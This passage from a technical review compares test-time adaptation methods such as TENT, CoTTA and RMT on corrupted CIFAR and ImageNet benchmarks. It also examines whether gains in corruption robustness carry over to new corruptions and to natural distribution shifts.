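With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 prediction has an entropy of 0.33. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, predictions with lower entropy are more often right, and stronger corruption raises the entropy. TENT therefore uses entropy as a stand-in for the error, because measuring the error requires labels.

For each batch, TENT recomputes μ and σ, classifies the pictures, and then takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the average entropy. The step takes effect from the next batch. All other weights, more than 99% of the total, stay fixed. This matters because a network can reach zero entropy by putting every picture in the same class with full confidence. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues let TENT update all the weights, it never beat the unadapted network.

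At severity 5, a 26-layer ResNet had an error of 40.8% on CIFAR-10-C without adaptation, 17.3% with new normalization statistics and 14.3% with TENT. On CIFAR-100-C the errors were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. In these runs the network adapted to the test pictures before classifying them. TENT did not reduce the error on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of unedited photographs.

### CoTTA and the continual protocol

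*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) set a harder task, which has since become the standard one. The model receives 10,000 pictures for each of the 15 corruptions at severity 5, one corruption after another, from Gaussian noise to JPEG compression, and has to classify each batch as it arrives. It gets no signal when the corruption changes, and it is never reset to its original weights.

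TENT does badly when it isn't reset between corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C its average error is 18.6% if it starts afresh at each corruption and 20.7% if it doesn't, which is slightly worse than using new statistics alone. On CIFAR-100-C, without resets, it starts well, with 37.2% error on Gaussian noise, but ends at 90.4% on JPEG compression. Its average error is 60.9%, much worse than the 46.4% of a network that never adapts. The network trains on its own wrong predictions, which increases its confidence in them, and the errors carry over to the next corruption.

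Wang, Fink and colleagues' method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and treats each batch as follows:

1. The teacher classifies the pictures, and these predictions count for the score. If the original network has low confidence in a picture, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies to get a better training target.
2. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's targets. Here all the weights can change.
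3. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ, by θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, with α typically 0.999. A single bad batch therefore has little effect on the teacher.
4. Each of the student's weights has a 1% chance of returning to its original value.

With the usual batches of 200 pictures, each corruption lasts 50 steps, so about 40% of the weights return to their original values at least once during that time.

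The teacher alone lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C to 18.3%. Adding the altered copies lowers it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration lowers it to 16.2%. Restoration helps mainly late in the stream. It lowers the error on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, by only 0.2 points, but on contrast, the twelfth, by 3 points. The alterations include Gaussian blur, colour changes and Gaussian noise, which is also one of the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule about disclosing such overlap in training seems fair here too.

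RMT, a later method from Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, keeps the averaged teacher but changes the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the student no push when it agrees exactly with the teacher, and a very large one when the student is confident and the teacher isn't. RMT adds the same term with the roles swapped, where q is the teacher's prediction and p the student's:

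$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_c q_c\log p_c-\sum_c p_c\log q_c$$

It also pulls each picture's features towards the nearest class average, computed beforehand from the training set.

### How much each step adds

For CIFAR-10-C, the survey by Maharana and colleagues lists errors of 43.5% without adaptation, 20.4% with new statistics, 20.7% for TENT, 16.2% for CoTTA and 13.9% for RMT. These match the original papers, but the survey's CIFAR-100-C figures often differ from them. It lists 34.2% for TENT, where both Wang, Fink and colleagues and Döbler and colleagues report 60.9%, and 30.5% for CoTTA instead of 32.5%. The survey's TENT figure may come from a run with resets. The table gives the original papers' errors, in percent, at severity 5.

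| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| New statistics only | 20.4 | 35.4 |
| TENT, never reset | 20.7 | 60.9 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 |
| RMT, no training pictures during the test | 14.5 | 29.0 |
| RMT, with training pictures during the test | 13.9 | 27.6 |

New statistics account for 23 of the 30 points between no adaptation and the best RMT result on CIFAR-10-C. They account for 11 of the 19 points on CIFAR-100-C, so the more elaborate methods contribute a larger share of the improvement there.

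RMT's 13.9% also depends on continued training on labelled CIFAR pictures during the test, which the other methods don't do. Even the 14.5% version makes a warm-up pass over 50,000 training pictures before the test. Without that pass, its error is 16.7%, slightly worse than CoTTA's. On CIFAR-100-C, RMT's error without the warm-up is 30.1%, which is still better than CoTTA's.

The survey's best result on CIFAR-10-C is 12.6% error, from Continual-MAE. This method hides the parts of a picture that the network is least certain about and trains the network to reconstruct their edge patterns. It uses a vision transformer instead of a WideResNet, and the survey gives no unadapted error for it, so the result doesn't show an improvement from 43.5%. RMT reaches 12.5% on the WideResNet if it takes four gradient steps per batch and replays training pictures.

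Wang, Fink and colleagues confirm that the WideResNet comes from RobustBench, so its results can be roughly compared with the leaderboard. Döbler and colleagues ran a gradual test in which each corruption rises from severity 1 to 5 and then falls back. Using new statistics alone gave an error of 13.7%. Weighting all five severities equally would make the error about 14.4%, or 85.6% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for the same network without adaptation. AugMix reaches 88.82% without adaptation.

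### Where adaptation breaks down

All of these methods rely on estimates from a batch, which are poor when the batch is small. Döbler and colleagues recomputed the statistics from only the most recent pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 21.9% with the last 32 pictures and 26.3% with the last eight, still far better than with no adaptation. On CIFAR-100-C, the error with eight pictures was 43.8%, so most of the improvement over no adaptation was lost. Mixing in the training statistics helps, and Schneider and colleagues improved results on ImageNet-C this way with only a single picture.

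A large batch can also give misleading statistics if its pictures are too similar. If they all show frogs, the average features are those of frogs, and subtracting them removes some of the evidence the model uses to recognize frogs. The standard protocol mixes the classes, but nearby frames of a video often show similar things. *AR-TTA* (2023) tested existing methods on streams of driving images and found that they did much worse than the unadapted model. They had particular trouble estimating the statistics from small batches of similar pictures.

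Many transformers use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes its statistics within each picture, so there are no training-set averages to replace. Wang, Fink and colleagues tested a transformer with a single batch-normalisation layer on labelling the pixels of driving scenes, in ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow. On a measure of overlap with the correct labels, where higher is better, the unadapted network scored 56.7, while replacing the statistics gave 52.0, TENT 52.3 and CoTTA 58.6. Maharana and colleagues attribute TENT's failure on this task to the missing batch normalisation. That is probably only part of the reason, since TENT matched the unadapted network in the first round and had dropped to about 48 by the tenth.

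That slow decline is the most serious problem for a system that has to run for months. Maharana and colleagues write that TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the 15 corruptions, which is worse than no adaptation. They give no table or citation for this, but TENT's collapse on CIFAR-100-C within one round makes it plausible. They describe CoTTA as stable over many rounds, but *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) reports that CoTTA's random restoration can't prevent forgetting on ImageNet-C with 50,000 pictures per corruption.

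A blunter remedy, used by Press and colleagues in *RDumb* (2023), is to return the whole model to its original state at regular intervals. They also built a benchmark of very long streams in which one corruption gradually turns into the next. RDumb is an awkward baseline for the field because a method that learns continually ought to beat one that regularly discards what it has learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after every reset, that the best interval probably varies from case to case, and that Press and colleagues tested only common corruptions. However, it claims only that its own method performs comparably, without an interval to tune.

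### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Lowering entropy makes a network more confident whether or not it is right. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran TENT on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise images and found that the network's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, had tripled by the end of the run.

Nam and colleagues' method, SICL, keeps the network's predicted class but replaces its confidence. It takes a picture's features from the network's first layer and randomly changes their means and standard deviations, which alters the picture's style but should preserve its content. It then counts how many of these variants the network assigns to the same class as the original. If 16 of 20 match, the initial confidence is 80%, and a further factor lowers it when the network seems to have collapsed. SICL needs no labels or gradient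 steps and works with any of the adaptation methods. Nam and colleagues report a calibration error 13 percentage points lower than with earlier calibration methods. They describe this as an average in the abstract and a maximum in the introduction, so the typical gain may be smaller.

### Limits of the standard protocol

Maharana and colleagues warn against treating the continual scores as a measure of adaptation in general, because the corruptions always come in the same order and methods may implicitly exploit this. The order affects the results. In Döbler and colleagues' gradual test, RMT's error at severity 5 fell from 14.5% to 10.4% because the milder pictures came first, while TENT's rose from 20.7% to 25.1%. Each corruption also lasts exactly 10,000 pictures. Few researchers have tried streams where the corruption changes at irregular intervals, and the results there are generally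 worse.

Because the tests use severity 5 throughout, methods are never tested on a mostly clean stream, where adapting could do more harm than good. The large, well-mixed batches favour teacher–student methods such as RMT. Every test picture also belongs to one of the known classes. A camera in use will eventually see something else, such as a bicycle, and TENT would then train a CIFAR-10 network to be more certain that the bicycle is a truck or another of its ten classes.

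## Whether a high score carries over to new corruptions and real photographs

In use, a model will be given images with kinds of damage outside the 15 main corruptions, as well as undamaged photographs that differ from its training pictures, a difference called natural shift. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C carries over to other programmed corruptions, but there is much less evidence that it carries over to natural shift.

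### Augmentations that resemble the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with one kind of edit at a time, none of them a blur, and tested the networks on motion blur. Geometric edits, such as shifting the picture sideways, raised accuracy a lot, but colour edits did not raise it. The training overlaid several edited copies of each picture, as AugMix does, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur.

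To measure this kind of resemblance, they use the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network as a description of a picture x, written $\hat f(x)$. They describe an edit t by the average change it makes to that layer:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

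where A is a sample of 100,000 edits from the scheme. The distance runs from the corruption's average effect to the single closest edit, however far away the others are. Mintun and colleagues chose the closest edit because networks need very little practice. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

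They then took nine of AugMix's basic edits, five geometric and four of colour, and trained a separate network with each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 means the two rankings match exactly). It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

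A second experiment is closer to a causal test. Mintun and colleagues ranked 100,000 random AugMix edits by their similarity to the test corruptions and trained on only part of the list. Training on about 100 of the closest edits was enough to beat training on the full range, though close edits lowered the error by only about one point. Training on the least similar edits raised it by about five points. AugMix without its special loss has an error of about 13%, compared with 27% for ordinary training, so even the least similar edits seem to keep more than half of the benefit.

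### Ten corruptions chosen to look different

If resemblance explains part of the score, accuracy should be lower on corruptions that don't resemble the originals. Mintun and colleagues built a set of such corruptions, CIFAR-10-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions and searched for the ten farthest from the originals in their feature space, while keeping an ordinary network's average error about the same as on the originals. They fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The ten include checkerboards, lines, ripples, sparkles and the colour fringes that a poor lens produces.

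| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-10-C-bar (%) | Share of the gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of each picture, does worst, and even its 33% overstates how well it handles new corruptions. Its whole gain comes from one of them, blue noise, where the error falls from 42.9% to 9.0%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their measure may have missed the similarity. Over the other nine corruptions, Patch Gaussian's average error is 25.5%, against 25.4% for ordinary training. AugMix's is 16.7%, so its gain doesn't depend on blue noise.

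Siedel and colleagues tested newer and stronger methods on both sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Passes | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 71.55 | 70.5 | 48.11 | 46.66 |
| Random erasing | 300 | 72.86 | 78.37 | 48.8 | 52.32 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 300 | 74.61 | 80.29 | 53.04 | 58.1 |
| AugMix | 300 | 86.57 | 82.5 | 62.97 | 58.31 |
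| TrivialAugment | 300 | 87.1 | 84.28 | 64.99 | 58.64 |
| Their best recipe | 300 | 92.41 | 86.5 | 73.04 | 62.56 |
| Their best recipe | 600 | 93.54 | 88.4 | 74.9 | 64.31 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 22.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 17.9 on the new corruptions, so about four fifths of the gain carries over. On CIFAR-100, the rises are 26.8 and 17.7 points, so about two thirds carries over. The best model trained for twice as many passes as the ordinary one, but the shares barely change when both train for 300 passes, at 77% and 64%.

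Choosing a method only by its score on the original corruptions would have ruled out two that do relatively better on new ones. Random erasing, which blanks out part of the picture, adds only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C but 7.9 on the new set, probably because some of the new corruptions, such as checkerboards and lines, also hide parts of the picture. Mixup combined with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, is ten points behind AugMix on CIFAR-100-C but level with it on CIFAR-100-C-bar.

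Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, found the same blind spot in ImageNet-C. They say two corruptions overlap if training on either one also helps with the other. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap heavily, so the average gives a lot of weight to one broad skill. They also wrote two new corruptions, a plain border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it, and neither overlapped with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C. Of four networks known for good ImageNet-C scores, three did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both new corruptions. The fourth, trained with AugMix, did slightly better on the border and no better on the square.

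Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the main 15 to show whether a method generalises. They would prefer researchers to tune on one group of corruptions and test on another that looks different.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Part of the gain that carries over comes from better classification in general. Siedel and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 model is 5.7 points more accurate than the ordinary one on clean pictures, which could account for about a third of its 17.7-point gain on the new corruptions.

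Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, remove this part by comparing each model with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would have. They estimate β by fitting a line, on a logit scale, through models trained without any robustness method. Suppose ordinary models that score 76% on the standard set usually score 64% on the shifted one. A model that scores 76% and 66% then has an effective robustness of two points. If it reached 66% only because its standard accuracy had risen to 78%, its effective robustness might well be zero.

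Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that, in most cases, robustness to programmed changes carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, but it didn't help reliably, and at best it narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

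Results on some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy on new datasets better than results on others. But models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so a developer can't use the correlation to build a better model.

### Photographs that really are blurry

ImageNetV2 is an indirect test of corruption training, since its photographs weren't chosen for being blurred or noisy. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. AugMix combined with DeepAugment had the lowest error. DeepAugment distorts pictures by running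 them through an image-to-image network with randomly disturbed weights.

This is the best evidence that a programmed corruption can substitute for a real one. However, it covers only blur, and because the test used 1,000 pictures, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to about three points.

The same two augmentations also helped on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They cut a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed. Taori and colleagues agree on this case and put the effective robustness at 11.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no benefit when models trained on North American shopfronts were tested on French ones. AugMix lowered the error from 56.7% to 55.4%, and the other augmentations raised it.

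So corruption training seems to help when texture or sharpness changes, but seems to do little when the objects themselves look different. Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance may also explain the conflicting results, with gains carrying over to real shifts that look like the programmed corruptions, but they did not test this on real photographs.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether choosing corruptions differently would better predict how much accuracy models lose under natural shifts. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by overlap and built benchmarks by randomly drawing three from each category. Across 21 models, accuracy drops on these benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.748 with drops on five natural test sets, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. The gain was largest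 on ImageNet-R (0.707 against 0.565), but on ImageNetV2 the new benchmarks did worse than ImageNet-C (0.785 against 0.857).

Laugros and colleagues' correlation of 0.857 is far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues report for the same pair of tests, but the two groups measure different things. Taori and colleagues use effective robustness, which removes the effect of clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues use the raw drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate models on any shifted set. They say that the clean accuracies they compare are similar, but their models range from a ResNet-18 to a far larger network pretrained on extra data. Much of their correlation may therefore reflect clean accuracy.

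### New photographs of CIFAR's classes

All of these results on natural shift come from larger pictures. For CIFAR-10, the main evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which trained many kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and plotted their accuracy on the standard test set against their accuracy on other test sets. Both axes are scaled with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The table shows how closely the models follow a straight line; an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

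| Shifted test set | What it contains | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | new photographs, collected as for CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | a second such collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CINIC-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | programmed corruption | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | programmed corruption | 0.940 | 519 |

For Gaussian noise, the R² is only 0.44. Models with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly on noisy pictures, but they hardly differ on new photographs. AugMix more than halved the error on CIFAR-10-C but barely changed the clean error. If networks trained with AugMix follow the same line as the others, AugMix should barely change their error on CIFAR-10.1. This is an inference, because Miller and colleagues compare each test set only with clean accuracy.

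They offer a simple model of why noise is different. Take two classes that form round clouds of points, and let a shift rescale the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also move them in a random direction. In many dimensions, that random direction almost never lines up with the one a linear classifier uses, so it does little harm, and

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

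where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. With α/γ = 0.7, a clean accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, and 90% becomes 81.5%, whatever the classifier.

The rule fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so real data form long, thin clouds, and adding independent noise to every pixel makes them rounder. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding noise with the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10, and the R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Accuracy under ordinary pixel noise, where many training methods make their largest gains, is therefore unusually weakly correlated with clean accuracy.

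None of these studies compares CIFAR-10-C scores with accuracy on real 32×32 photographs that are noisy, foggy or out of focus. Such photographs would also be hard to define. When software shrinks a picture from 1,000 pixels across to 32 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 1,000 old ones. This reduces independent noise by a factor of about 31, so noise as strong as CIFAR-10-C's severity 5 would almost disappear. The closest real counterpart is probably a small crop from a larger picture, such as a distant road sign in a frame from a car's camera.

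### From small pictures to large ones

Results on CIFAR-10-C also predict results on ImageNet-C poorly, as Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in their early README. Mintun and colleagues tested the same methods on both. AugMix cut the error by 59% on CIFAR-10-C (from 27.0% to 11.1%) but by only 15% on ImageNet-C (from 58.1% to 49.2%). Its lead over Patch Gaussian was six percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and a tenth of a point on ImageNet-C.

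Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on every corruption follows clean accuracy more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and they leave the reason as an open question. It is therefore easier on CIFAR-10-C for a method to raise its corruption score without becoming a better classifier.

### Models trained on the web

The corruptions are new to a network trained only on CIFAR's 50,000 photographs, unless its augmentations imitate them. Web-scale training data probably includes some of them already. Li and colleagues argue that a high score from a model trained on such data therefore doesn't show whether the model has become better at handling unfamiliar pictures.

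Exposure is probably not the whole explanation. Mintun and colleagues tested a large network pretrained on Instagram pictures. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, their new set for larger pictures, compared with 58.1% and 57.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The larger network kept nearly all of its lead on the new corruptions, although its size accounts for some of that lead, and Instagram pictures contain many odd visual effects.

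Li and colleagues built LAION-C, a benchmark of six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on LAION, a huge collection of pictures from the web. They also tested people on the same pictures in a laboratory. People had outperformed models in earlier comparisons of this kind, but on LAION-C the best models matched or beat the best human observers.
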